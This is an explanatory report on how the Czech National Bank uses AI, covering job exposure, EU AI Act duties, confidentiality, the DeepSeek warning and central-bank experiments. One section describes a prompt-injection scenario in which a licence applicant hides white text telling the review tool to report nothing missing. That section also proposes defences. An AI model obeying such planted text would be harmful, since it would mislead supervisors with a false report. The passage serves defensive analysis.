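Most employees have low exposure, and a smaller group has much more. For example, if 80 of 100 employees had an exposure of 15% and the other 20 had 56%, the average would be 23.2%. Workers who edit texts are among the most exposed, and people who pour and finish concrete are among the least. The economists write in their conclusion that about a quarter of employees work in occupations that AI can meaningfully affect. The 23.2% average does not by itself support that claim, which is about the share of employees rather than the share of tasks.

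### What this means for work at the bank

By most of these measures, staff at the CNB's headquarters are more exposed than the average Czech employee. Finance and insurance have the highest exposure of any sector, and exposure is higher in big cities, including Prague, than in rural districts. It is also higher among graduates and rises with pay, although it dips slightly among people who earn more than CZK 100,000 a month. The economists suggest this is because their jobs more often involve management, strategy or highly specialised work. Women are more exposed than men at almost every age, mainly because of their occupations, such as administration. The bank's cash-handling staff are presumably much less exposed, because someone has to move and check banknotes by hand.

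These figures make a five percent saving from AI quite plausible today. If tasks took up working time in proportion to their number, an office with the average exposure of 23.2% could free 5% of its time by doing the exposed tasks about 22% faster:

23.2% × 21.6% = 5.0%

An office with an exposure of 40% would need a gain of only 12.5% to account for the cut, so AI could have caused a cut of this size. The timing makes that doubtful, however, because the bank did not have these tools in 2023.

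Whether faster work leads to layoffs depends partly on which skills AI can perform. *The Rise of Generative AI* (2025), the working paper on the American model, distinguishes the core skills of a job from its side skills. AI that can keep accounts helps a doctor by taking over a side task and leaving more time for patients, but it may replace a bookkeeper, whose core skill is keeping accounts. In the model, weak AI helps all workers because side skills are simpler than core skills. As AI improves, it first threatens the core skills of lower-paid jobs, while white-collar workers stay safe for longer.

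By this reasoning, a CNB supervisor who judges whether a firm's risk controls would work is better protected than an assistant who mainly summarises documents for the supervisor. Both jobs may be highly exposed to AI, but AI would speed up the supervisor's preparation and do much of the assistant's job. The model also implies that the supervisor's protection will weaken as AI becomes more capable. The bank has not promised to keep either kind of post. When it created the AI Division, it said only that the total number of posts would not rise.

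## Which rules and safeguards apply to AI inside the bank?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act applies to the CNB as it does to other organisations that use AI at work, but the bank's known uses probably all fall outside the Act's strictly regulated high-risk category. Secrecy law matters more from day to day, because it limits which documents staff may give to an outside service. The two main safeguards the bank has described are processing sensitive data on its own server and having its experts make the final decision on licences. The bank has not published its rules for staff or the results of any security tests.

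### Provider and deployer

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in Czechia, according to the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Czech Republic*. An organisation's duties under the Act depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. An organisation that uses its own system has both sets of duties, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's press release *2 August 2026 as a key date for the transparency rules* (2026).

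Microsoft and OpenAI are the providers of Copilot Chat and ChatGPT, and the CNB is only a deployer. The bank is probably the provider of CNB AI Chat, though not of the models inside it, because it combined models and a chat window made by others, gave the result its own name and opened it to staff. The same reasoning applies to the HR Bot, and would apply to the licence-review tools if the bank built them, but it has not said whether it did.

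### Which uses are high-risk?

Most of the Act's demanding rules concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. Only the list is likely to matter to a central bank. It names particular uses in eight areas, including employment, education, migration and access to essential services. One use listed under essential services is AI that assesses whether a person can repay a loan.

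A listed system is exempt if it does only a minor task, such as sorting documents before a person assesses them, and does not profile people. The provider must document why the exemption applies before putting the system into use, and must still register it. The registration form is now simpler, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

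An organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must keep its logs for at least six months and have trained people oversee it. Employers must also tell staff before using such a system on them, and public bodies must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights.

The table gives the most likely classification of the bank's main uses. The bank has not published its own.

| Use | Bank's likely role | Likely category | What could change it |
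|---|---|---|---|
| CNB AI Chat | Provider and deployer | Not high-risk | An employee uses it for a task on the list |
| Copilot Chat, ChatGPT | Deployer | Not high-risk | The same |
| HR Bot | Provider and deployer | Not high-risk | It starts to influence decisions about individual employees |
| Licence review | Deployer, perhaps also provider | Probably not high-risk | A court or regulator reads the list broadly |
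| Forecasting | Provider and deployer | Not high-risk | Very little |

Forecasting is the easiest case, because an estimate of inflation or GDP decides nothing about any particular person.

The HR Bot operates in a listed area, employment, but the list covers tools that help to select, promote, dismiss or evaluate people. A bot that explains how to apply for parental leave does none of this. If a manager asked it which of two employees deserved a bonus, and it answered from their records, the classification would probably change. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final decision.

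The experts' final say on licence applications would not by itself keep a review tool out of the high-risk category. The better argument for excluding these tools is that the list of high-risk uses does not include the licensing of financial firms. Its closest entries concern individuals' access to benefits, credit and insurance, and the work of the police. Some doubt remains because a licence file also contains evidence about the competence and reputation of the firm's managers, and a tool that assessed those would be assessing people. The guidelines cannot settle such questions because, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national authorities are likely to follow the guidelines.

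General chat tools carry a different risk, because staff can use them for purposes the Act treats as high-risk. The bank did not design CNB AI Chat for recruitment, but a personnel officer could upload 60 CVs and ask it for the best five. Ranking job applicants is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and an organisation that uses an ordinary system for such a purpose takes on the provider's duties for it. Every employee has access to the tool, so the bank needs a clear rule against these uses, or at least a way to notice them.

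### The dates after the July 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. The table combines the new dates, taken from Lewis Silkin's summary and the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), with the earlier dates that the amendment did not change.

| Date | What applies from then |
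|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as reading employees' emotions at work; the duty to support staff training |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI output from systems already on the market before August 2026; new bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses on the Annex III list |
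| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

High-risk systems on the market before 2 December 2027 generally come under the rules only if they are substantially modified later, but those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unmodified. The CNB is a legal person under public law, so this deadline would presumably apply to it. It may matter little in practice, since the bank is unlikely to be using its present models in 2030.

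### Training and transparency

The Act's training duty applies to every deployer, whatever the risk. The original version required organisations to ensure that staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly and recognise its dangers. According to Lewis Silkin, the amended version requires them only to take measures that support AI literacy. A bank can therefore comply by running courses and keeping a record of them, without testing whether each employee learned anything. The CNB lists its AI tools in some detail on its web page but doesn't mention training. It says the AI Division spreads good practice between departments, which may include training.

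The transparency duties depend on who will see the AI's output. A provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. It should be obvious to an employee who opens a tool called CNB AI Chat or HR Bot.

Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video so that software can detect them. This is difficult for text, because anyone can copy the words without any hidden label attached to the file. CNB AI Chat opened in spring 2026 and the HR Bot, which runs inside it, opened in September. The marking duty may therefore have started on different dates for the two tools, but both dates had passed by December 2026. The Act allows exceptions, for instance for tools that only help with standard editing. The bank has not said whether it marks the chat tool's answers or relies on an exception.

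The duty most visible to the public is labelling AI-generated text. If the bank published an AI-written article about inflation without review, it would have to label the article as AI-generated. It would not need the label if a person reviewed the text and the bank took editorial responsibility for it. A central bank would want to review such texts anyway, since a wrong word about interest rates can move markets.

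### Is the bank also a supervisor of AI?

A government bill would make the CNB a supervisor of AI under Czech law. The bill names the Czech Telecommunication Office as the main authority. The central bank would oversee AI at banks, insurers and other firms it already supervises, and the data protection office would also have a role, according to the Czech political news site Domácí Politika in *Dozor nad AI dostane ČTÚ. Unijní termín Česko minulo před rokem* (2026). The government approved the bill on 9 November 2026, but parliament still has to pass it, Brejlová reported for Lupa.cz in *Česko má Radu pro umělou inteligenci, členy jsou Pěchouček nebo Rehák*.

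Czechia is late in naming its supervisors, which EU countries were supposed to do by 2 August 2025, and the industry ministry has warned that the European Commission could take action over the delay. The ministry therefore wants the law to take effect on the fifteenth day after its publication. The Domácí Politika article gives August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules, although the Omnibus had already postponed them.

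The bank has duties under the AI Act whether or not the Czech bill passes, but penalties depend on the bill becoming law. The bill would cap fines for public bodies at CZK 10 million. The Czech Telecommunication Office (CTU) says that until the bill passes, it can use only those powers that do not affect anyone's rights or obligations. CTU set up a department for AI supervision in September 2026 to prepare.

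The AI Act normally gives financial supervisors oversight of the high-risk systems that financial firms use in their services, typically software that a bank uses to score mortgage applicants. The CNB was discussing the subject with the industry well before the government approved the bill. The programme for a round table in March 2025, ČNB's *Využití umělé inteligence ve finančním sektoru* (2025) (roughly, "The use of artificial intelligence in the financial sector"), included a CNB presentation on the AI Act and the Czech market.

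None of this makes the CNB the supervisor of its own AI. The telecommunication office seems the natural authority for tools such as CNB AI Chat, because it would be the main supervisor and the CNB would cover only the firms it oversees. But an outside inspection could touch on confidential files and the central bank's legal independence, and press reports on the bill do not explain how it deals with this. The European Commission's AI Office would supervise ChatGPT because, according to Orrick, the Omnibus gave it sole oversight of systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

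The two roles may still influence each other. Supervisors who use AI tools will find it easier to ask sensible questions about a lender's AI tools. In turn, a lender that has to document how its staff check a model's results could reasonably ask whether the CNB does the same, even if the law requires less of the CNB.

### Confidentiality

The CNB holds other people's confidential information in several capacities. It is the central bank and supervisor, and Česká národní rada's *Zákon o České národní bance* (1992), the law on the bank, also makes it the authority that deals with failing financial firms.

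As a supervisor, the Czech National Bank must protect what it learns about individual firms. The Czech banking act includes a duty of confidentiality, according to the summary in Dostupný advokát's *Zákon o bankách* (1992). EU banking law allows supervisors to disclose confidential information only in a summary or aggregate form that does not identify individual banks, with certain exceptions. MiCA also imposes professional secrecy on the people who supervise crypto firms.

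These laws do not mention chatbots, and whether uploading text to a cloud service counts as disclosure may depend on the contract and on who at the provider can read the text. Even if a supervisor deletes a lender's name before asking ChatGPT to shorten a report, a reader who knows the market may well recognise "a regional lender with large losses on office buildings in Brno". Text processed on the bank's own server does not reach an outside company, so disclosure to a provider is hardly a concern there.

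The CNB also belongs to the European System of Central Banks, even though Czechia does not use the euro. The system's statute forbids staff of the national central banks to disclose professional secrets, even after they leave. The ban would cover confidential papers that the CNB receives from the European Central Bank, so a careless upload by CNB staff could expose another institution's plans.

Personal data come under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A licence application contains managers' CVs and often evidence about criminal records. A question to the HR Bot may reveal an illness or a pregnancy. The bank needs a legal basis for processing such data and must limit who can see them, even when the data stay inside the bank. If it uses a cloud provider, it also needs a contract that requires the provider to follow the bank's instructions, and extra protection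 if the data go outside the EU.

The GDPR also restricts decisions about people that a machine makes alone. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Having a person merely approve the machine's result may therefore not be enough to avoid the restriction. The rule does not protect crypto firms, because they are companies, but it could matter if a tool rated a manager's reputation and staff simply accepted the rating.

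Czech cybersecurity law changed shortly before the bank bought its AI server. Parlament České republiky's *Zákon o kybernetické bezpečnosti* (2025) covers public authorities and companies. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and implements the EU's NIS2 directive, according to *Cybersecurity and AI Act*, a guide by the law firm ARROWS. Organisations under the law must identify threats, assess their possible impact, take security measures and keep monitoring the risks. NIS2 excludes central banks from its definition of public administration, but a country may choose to cover them. The CNB runs payments between Czech banks, so at least some of its systems probably come under the Czech law.

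### The DeepSeek warning and Qwen

One of the two models in CNB AI Chat, Qwen, comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, has warned against the products of another Chinese AI company, DeepSeek, but its warning does not cover Qwen.

NÚKIB's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), dated 9 July, covers the use of DeepSeek's apps, websites and programming interfaces on devices that connect to important Czech information systems. The agency rated the threat "High", meaning likely to very likely. The warning obliges organisations under the cybersecurity law to include the threat in their risk assessments at that level, but does not itself ban the products. The government banned DeepSeek products in the state administration the same day, according to Radio Prague International's *Cyber Office warns against using products from Chinese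 company DeepSeek*.

The agency's main concern was where the data go. DeepSeek's app stores users' questions on servers in China, where the authorities can obtain them, and Chinese law obliges companies to support the intelligence services. NÚKIB therefore exempted DeepSeek's open-source models if an organisation runs them locally "without the ability to communicate with servers" that DeepSeek or its affiliates use. The exemption also requires the entire source code to be public and open to analysis. Taken literally, this is demanding, because developers often publish a model's parameters without the data or programs used to train it.

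Alibaba is not part of DeepSeek, so the CNB does not need this exemption for Qwen, but much of the agency's reasoning about Chinese law would apply to Alibaba too. The warning also cites a report from one of NÚKIB's partners that DeepSeek's app sends data to servers in Russia managed by Zhejiang Taobao Network, an Alibaba subsidiary. These concerns would be a good reason not to send confidential text to Alibaba's online version of Qwen, but they apply much less to a copy on the bank's own server. NÚKIB's *Warning* (2025), issued that September, is broader and covers transfers of data to China and remote administration from there. A properly isolated server would avoid both.

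Isolating a model takes some work because the software around it can connect to outside systems, even though the model's parameters cannot. CSIRT-MU's *Warning*, from the security team of Masaryk University in Brno, points out that even a local model can send requests over the internet unless the organisation blocks them. The CNB has not described the network rules that keep conversations and documents inside the bank.

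A local copy also keeps any biases the developer trained into it. NÚKIB found that DeepSeek's chatbot refused to discuss the 1989 events in Tiananmen Square and repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. A similar slant in Qwen would hardly affect a summary of a Czech firm's accounts, but it might matter to an economist who asks about risks to trade with China. In CNB AI Chat, staff can easily compare Qwen's answers with those of the chat's other model, from OpenAI.

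### Invented facts

A language model's false statements are especially hard to spot when they come with a citation that looks right. For example, a model asked which rule requires a crypto firm to have two managers may cite an article of MiCA that exists but concerns something else.

The CNB's main safeguard is that people remain responsible for the result. Assistants that answer from a chosen set of documents also help. The bank has not published an error rate for either the chat tool or the HR Bot. It could measure one with fairly little effort by writing 200 questions with known answers and rerunning them whenever it changes the model.

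### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives the user's request and the attached document as one sequence of tokens. It cannot always distinguish the user's instructions from instructions that someone else wrote into the document. An attack that exploits this weakness is called prompt injection.

A crypto firm could, for instance, add a line in white letters on a white page saying that the reviewer has already confirmed all the attachments and should report nothing missing. An official would not see the line, but software that extracts the text would pass it to the model. The tool might then report that the application is complete. Licence applicants have a motive to try this, so the licence review is more exposed to such manipulation than most of the bank's uses of AI. Running the model locally does not help, because the hidden text comes from the applicant.

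The bank has published no specific defence. The experts' final say is only a partial defence, since an official who reads the tool's report but not the document itself may not notice that an attachment is missing. The bank could convert each page into an image and extract only the text that a person would see. It could also plant such instructions in test files to find out how often they work. It would also be wise to limit what the tool can do, because a model that can open other files or send emails could leak secrets as well as produce a misleading report.

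### Leaks through cloud services

If an employee pastes confidential text into a cloud tool, a security breach at the provider, an incorrect setting or a foreign court order could expose the text.

The bank's main safeguard is CNB AI Chat, its local alternative to Copilot Chat and ChatGPT. The bank has not published a rule on which kinds of document may go into those two services, or said whether software blocks or records forbidden uploads. It may well have such rules, since organisations often keep their security measures private. But publishing a general classification of documents would help attackers little and would let outsiders judge whether the hybrid arrangement is safe.

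### Staff who stop checking

Human review protects the bank only if people do it carefully, and they have less reason to when the tool is usually right. Suppose a set of applications contains 1,000 defects and the tool finds 900. Staff who still read everything carefully find 80 of the other 100, so 20 get through. If staff come to trust the tool and find only 20 of the 100, 80 get through. If the bank then buys a better tool that finds 950, but staff still catch only a fifth of what it misses, 40 get through, twice as many as with the worse tool and careful staff.

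Michl described this danger before the bank had most of its current AI tools. In an interview, *Aleš Michl on tackling inflation, Friedman’s legacy and ditching DSGE* (Jeffery, 2024), he borrowed the term "automation complacency" from the car industry, where, he said, "an overreliance on automation can lead to neglect in monitoring". He thinks it is often best to step back and apply judgement.

Michl was talking about the bank's main forecasting model. Jeffery had asked why the board ignored it when setting interest rates in 2022, and Michl made the remark as part of his defence. The warning also applies to language models, but the model's output was easier to question in his example because the board had months to discuss one controversial recommendation and its members had strong views of their own. An official who checks the fortieth licence document of the week has less time and less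 reason to suspect that a particular result is wrong.

The AI Act addresses the same problem by requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. The bank's tools are probably not high-risk, so this specific requirement probably doesn't apply to them. The bank has not said how it makes sure that its licensing experts keep checking the tool's results. It could have staff review a random sample of documents without seeing those results, or insert known errors into a few files and record how many the reviewers find.

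## How do other central banks organise AI, and what gains have they measured?

In late 2024, most AI projects at central banks belonged to individual departments, although about two in five banks had a central body to coordinate the work. Two randomised experiments have since measured how generative AI affects the work of central bank employees, using tools that produce text and code. In Slovakia, most participants worked better and faster with generative AI. In Ireland, it helped staff answer questions about a long document but made their data analysis less accurate.

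### Three ways to organise the work

A central bank can have one unit build AI tools for every department. It can also use a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which a core team supplies the servers, models and common rules, and specialists in each department build the tools their colleagues need. Or it can let each department run its own projects.

Separate projects start quickly and stay close to the users, and little is lost if a small one fails. A central unit can prevent the duplication and security gaps that separate projects tend to cause, but it may create a queue. If 12 departments each want a tool and the unit can build four a year, the last department waits three years. The hub-and-spoke arrangement shortens the queue, but it needs AI specialists in every department, and central banks find them hard to recruit.

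*Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 60 jurisdictions, conducted between September and November 2024 for the Irving Fisher Committee, a forum on central bank statistics at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Business departments had developed 68% of the AI projects, a specific unit ran 20%, and a chief data officer coordinated the other 12%. The table shows how the banks coordinated AI as a whole.

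| Coordination of AI | Share of central banks |
|---|---|
| Central body outside the IT department | 25% |
| Central body within the IT department | 14% |
| Decentralised | 10% |
| None yet | 39% |
| Other | 12% |

The CNB's AI Division is a central body within IT, which is less common than a central body outside IT. Banks that coordinate AI from outside IT often give the task to a chief data officer or a digital innovation officer. The CNB's arrangement also partly resembles a hub-and-spoke model, because representatives of other departments help develop each tool and the bank's economists still build their own forecasting models.

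Central coordination was more common in advanced economies (52%) than in emerging ones (28%). However, the survey's emerging group includes every respondent outside the euro area and eight named countries, so it would cover Czechia and even Britain.

Only about a quarter of AI projects had reached full-scale use. Araujo and colleagues suggest this is partly because a single department can run a pilot, but a regular service also needs the people in charge of IT, security, budgets and staff. A central unit is therefore likely to help most with turning a successful pilot into a service the whole bank can rely on. Being inside the IT department should make that step easier for the Czech division.

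### Spain's department for new technologies

The Banco de España, Spain's central bank, has given AI a higher place in its organisation. In 2024 it created a directorate-general for strategy, people and data from its former services directorate, according to its *Organisational changes*. In its Spanish-language announcement, the Banco de España (2024) said the directorate would drive innovation centrally and bring together the departments for financial information, statistics and information systems. The bank chose Mayte Ledo, until then Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI, to lead the directorate.

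The directorate's AI work centres on the Department of Experimentation and Application of New Technologies. The Banco de España (2025) advertised for a head of the department in July 2025. In *How AI is reshaping finance*, Ledo (2025) wrote that the department would focus on practical uses and on delivering finished tools, with particular attention to generative models and AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. She described the bank's approach as combining centralised resources with collaboration.

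The Banco de España's *Resolución de 23 de marzo de 2026, de la Comisión Ejecutiva* (2026), which sets out each directorate's duties, lists information systems and the promotion of AI as separate tasks of Ledo's directorate. The AI department therefore appears to be alongside the IT department, under the same director general. At the Czech National Bank, the head of the AI Division reports to the head of IT. If AI and IT staff disagree about whether a new tool is secure enough to launch, for example, the Spanish AI department can take the dispute to a superior responsible for both, whereas the Czech division's superior is a party to it. The Czech arrangement may also end such disputes sooner.

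Job advertisements give a rough idea of the scale of the Spanish effort. The Banco de España announced 25 posts for experts in AI and data science in March 2025 (Banco de España, 2025) and another 10 in May 2026 (Banco de España, 2026). Some of these posts may be in other departments, and the bank may not have filled them all. The CNB, by contrast, set up its division without adding to its total number of posts.

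The Spanish bank also has a partnership with the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which gives it access to high-performance computers and joint research programmes. The CNB owns a single eight-card server, a much smaller resource but one the bank controls entirely.

The Banco de España still needs to coordinate its statistical and financial information functions with the areas responsible for IT and AI, even though all of them belong to the same directorate. In July 2026 it began looking for an additional deputy director general to reinforce its work on data, and the duties include this coordination (Banco de España, 2026).

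### Shared tools in Japan, a specialist team in Ireland

The Bank of Japan has a shared AI tool for its headquarters and 32 branches. *Using AI for Macroeconomic Nowcasting and Forecasting* (Nakamura, 2026) describes it as a locally run language model combined with a search of the bank's own documents. Staff upload what they have heard about the economy, and colleagues can then ask the tool, for example, how a conflict in the Middle East would affect Japanese firms. Sharing the tool across the whole bank is useful because a report from one branch may answer a question in another.

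A more specialised Japanese tool drafts reports on financial markets. It uses a separate agent for each market, such as bonds, shares or foreign exchange, and another program to combine the agents' work. Economists then edit the draft. Nakamura does not say which unit built either tool, so the two tools are better evidence of what a central bank can do with AI than of how it should organise the work.

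The Central Bank of Ireland has a data science team in its directorate for supervisory risk, analytics and data. This places the team close to the supervisors, but it has also worked for the rest of the bank. Members of the team helped run the Irish experiment, which was open to all staff. A specialist team can evidently serve other departments without being part of IT.

### How common are self-hosted models?

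The CNB's mixture of local and cloud models is fairly typical. In the survey by Araujo and colleagues, 63% of central banks used both open and closed models, 14% used only closed ones, 14% only open ones, and 9% none. More than 40% preferred to run AI on their own premises. Of the banks surveyed, 26% did not allow external cloud services, 39% allowed them only for tests, and 35% used them in regular business.

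These figures do not show how many banks had a local chat tool like the CNB's, because the open models in the survey include older and much smaller language models that can sort texts into categories but cannot hold a conversation. Many of these run on an ordinary computer, whereas the CNB needed a costly server for its chat models.

Surveys also differ on how far central banks have come with AI. Araujo and colleagues found that 88% already used generative AI. Yet finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks* reports that more than 60% of respondents to another survey said AI did not yet support their core operations. Both can be true, since a bank might use a chatbot to translate emails but not use AI to manage its reserves. The second survey is small, as it came from a working group of ten central banks, NDTV reported.

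In *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking* (March 2026), Araujo, Bruno and colleagues describe central banks' use of the technology as increasing but often still experimental. According to Central Banking's *AI impact and usage growing in central bank economics departments*, some economics departments said in 2026 that AI had a "major impact" on their work, the first time any had said so since the publication began asking in 2023.

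### The Slovak experiment

Surveys of this kind show what central banks use, but not whether it helps. In *A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI*, Maršal and Perkowski (2025) tested this at the National Bank of Slovakia. Employees completed tasks that resembled their work, and the researchers randomly chose who could use generative AI. People who choose to use AI may be more skilled or motivated than their colleagues, but random assignment tends to even out such differences, so the remaining gap between the groups is probably due to the tool.

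The researchers designed the tasks around labour economists' distinction between routine and non-routine work. A routine task follows steps that someone could write down in advance, such as copying figures from a form into a table. A non-routine task requires judgement or original work, such as explaining why the figures have changed. Earlier waves of computerisation mostly replaced people in routine tasks and made them more productive in non-routine ones.

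AI greatly improved the quality and speed of most participants' work, and it helped more with non-routine than routine tasks. There was also some evidence that it helps more with cognitive and specialist work, but those effects were smaller. Less skilled employees gained most in quality, and highly skilled employees gained most in speed. A plausible explanation is that skilled analysts already write good memos, so AI mainly helps them finish sooner.

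Employees in routine jobs gained more from AI than their colleagues did, but AI helped them less with routine tasks than with work they didn't usually do. Maršal and Perkowski therefore simulated reassigning tasks among the bank's employees, and estimated that this could increase the bank's output by 7.3%.

An invented example shows how reassigning work can raise output. In an hour, a clerk can check 10 forms or write 2 pages, and an analyst can check 16 forms or write 5 pages. It makes sense for the clerk to check forms and the analyst to write. Now suppose AI raises the clerk's writing to 5 pages an hour and the analyst's to 7, but doesn't speed up form checking. If they keep the same tasks, they check 10 forms and write 7 pages an hour. If the clerk writes 5 pages instead, the analyst can write the other 2 in 17 minutes and check about 11 forms in the remaining 43, one more than before.

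The 7.3% comes from a simulation. A real bank would find it harder to achieve because it would have to retrain people, change job descriptions and persuade the analyst to check forms. The experiment also measured performance on set tasks, which is weaker evidence about a year of ordinary work, with its meetings, interruptions and unclear instructions.

The CNB knew of this research well before it created the AI Division. Maršal (2025) presented an earlier version, *Generative AI as Routine-Biased Technical Change*, at a seminar in Prague in April 2025. That version reported improvements for the "vast majority" of participants, which the July paper changed to "the majority".

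The finding on routine tasks is in some tension with the CNB's stated focus on using AI to streamline routine work. This may be partly because "routine" has two meanings. An official may call summarising a report routine because it happens every week, while an economist would call it non-routine because no fixed set of steps produces a good summary. For tasks that do follow fixed steps, an ordinary program may be cheaper and more reliable than a language model.

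### The Irish experiment

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 143 employees of the Central Bank of Ireland, about 7% of its staff. The researchers had registered their plan in a public trial registry in April 2024 (Carey, 2024), which makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the most favourable.

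Volunteers chose between a document task and a data task. They all first did a shorter exercise without AI to set a baseline for each person. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with or without a tool that used GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In the document task, participants answered questions about an insurer's report on its finances and risks. In the data task, they analysed a large set of insurance figures, and those without AI had a spreadsheet with ready-made summary tables. The graders did not know who had used AI.

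| Result | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: quality (0 to 4) | 1.89 | 2.21 | +17% |
| Documents: minutes | 50 | 33 | −34% |
| Data: score (out of 40) | 36.5 | 32.3 | −12% |
| Data: minutes | 32.5 | 33.5 | +3% (could be chance) |

In the document task, people with low baseline scores gained most. Their average quality score rose from 1.38 in the first exercise to 2.12 with AI. AI did well when the answer was in one section of the report and worse when participants had to collect information from across it. It may have the same weakness in the CNB's licence reviews, where staff look for contradictions between documents that may be hundreds of pages apart.

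The gain in quality may be overstated. Two of the questions seemed to need only a "yes" or "no", and 35% and 25% of the people without AI answered them that way. The graders gave such answers 0 or 1 point. The AI tool usually wrote longer answers, which earned more points, though perhaps only because the questions were unclear. When Fitzpatrick and colleagues adjusted for participants' backgrounds and baseline scores, the gain fell from 0.32 points to 0.23, an improvement of about 12% over working without AI, although two other adjustment methods gave 0.30 and 0.34.

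The data result also calls for caution because people chose their own task, and many in the data group were professionals who were already good at it. In the first exercise, 49 of them had a perfect score and 18 did not. AI could therefore do little to raise the group's scores, but it could lower them considerably by misleading people. Beginners might have gained from using it.

Participants timed themselves, about a quarter of the volunteers dropped out, and the AI tools failed for up to three hours at a time during the trial week. Some people spent time exploring the tool or checking its answers out of curiosity, so experienced users might be faster. The largest limitation today is the model's age. AI has improved so much at programming and mathematics since 2024 that the loss of accuracy in the data task may well have disappeared. Only a new trial could show whether it has, and the Irish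 design would be easy to repeat.

### Estimates that are not measurements

Much larger figures for central banks are calculated from data about jobs, not measured by testing what employees do with AI. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI and the Fed*, examined the tasks in each occupation at the US Federal Reserve and found considerable potential for efficiency gains. Kazinnik later estimated these gains from 360 job roles and the hours worked in them. Kim (2026), in *New York Fed could save 1.17M work hours annually through AI*, reported Kazinnik's estimate for open market operations, the trading the Federal Reserve uses to carry out its interest rate policy.

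Kazinnik estimates that AI could assist with 1.17 million hours of work, equivalent to 650 people each working 1,800 hours a year. The time saved would be smaller. If AI cut the time needed for that work by 20%, it would save 234,000 hours, or the work of 130 people. The CNB could make a similar estimate from its own job descriptions, but it would be no better a measure of what the division had achieved.

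### What the CNB would have to measure

The AI Division has a mandate to promote uses of AI with "measurable benefits". To measure them, the bank needs to know how long the work takes and how good it is without AI. If nobody recorded this before staff started using a tool, the bank can still measure it as the Irish researchers did, by having staff do a sample of tasks without the tool.

A comparison group is harder to find because every CNB employee already has CNB AI Chat and Copilot Chat. But the bank could introduce each new tool in stages. Suppose 20 teams want an assistant that answers questions about supervisory rules. The division could give it to ten randomly chosen teams in January and compare them with the other ten until those teams get it in April, a delay that would do little harm.

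If the bank cannot assign a tool at random, it can match users with similar colleagues who do not use it. *Generative AI and labour productivity*, a BIS study from 2024, did this with programmers at the Chinese company Ant Group. AI increased the number of lines of code they produced by more than 50%, but the gain was statistically significant only among junior staff. Matching gives weaker evidence than random assignment, because two programmers with the same job and experience may still differ in enthusiasm. Lines of code are also a poor measure of value, since a good programmer often solves a problem with fewer lines.

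The group has to be large enough for the effect the bank hopes to find. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is:

people per group = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

The standard deviation measures how much individual times vary. If it is 15 minutes, the bank needs 13 people per group to detect a saving of 17 minutes, as in the Irish document task, and 144 per group to detect a saving of 5 minutes. A small pilot can therefore confirm a large saving but will often miss a smaller one that is still worth having.

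Quality checks should use graders who do not know which answers involved AI, and questions that make clear how much detail the graders expect. The CNB also has to choose the right graders. Araujo, Bruno and colleagues describe research at the Bank of Italy in which people with more education and more familiarity with that bank's economic bulletin tended to prefer human-written summaries. If the CNB asked only newcomers to rate AI summaries, it might conclude that the summaries were good enough for the board.

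### From minutes per task to hours per year

The hours a tool saves in a year follow from a simple formula:

hours saved = users × tasks per week × weeks × minutes saved per task / 60

Suppose a CNB employee does three suitable document tasks a week for 44 weeks, or 132 tasks a year. In the optimistic case, AI saves 17 minutes on each task, as it did in Ireland. In the cautious case, it saves half that, because everyday tasks suit the tool less well than trial tasks do. In both cases, 5% of the answers contain a mistake that takes an hour to fix, and each user spends four hours a year on training. The table gives the result for one user.

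| Hours per user per year | Optimistic | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on tasks | 37.4 | 18.7 |
| Correcting mistakes | −6.6 | −6.6 |
| Training | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| **Net saving** | **26.8** | **8.1** |

Halving the minutes saved cuts the net saving by 70%, because the time spent on corrections and training stays the same. A trial that measures only how fast people finish a task would not show this effect.

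The bank then has to compare the saving with the full cost. Eight graphics cards at the retail price cost about CZK 2.1 million a year when spread over three years. This estimate assumes another CZK 1 million a year for the rest of the server and electricity, and two full-time employees to run it. If an hour of work costs the bank CZK 700 and a working year has 1,700 hours, the two employees cost about CZK 2.4 million a year. The total is about CZK 5.5 million a year.

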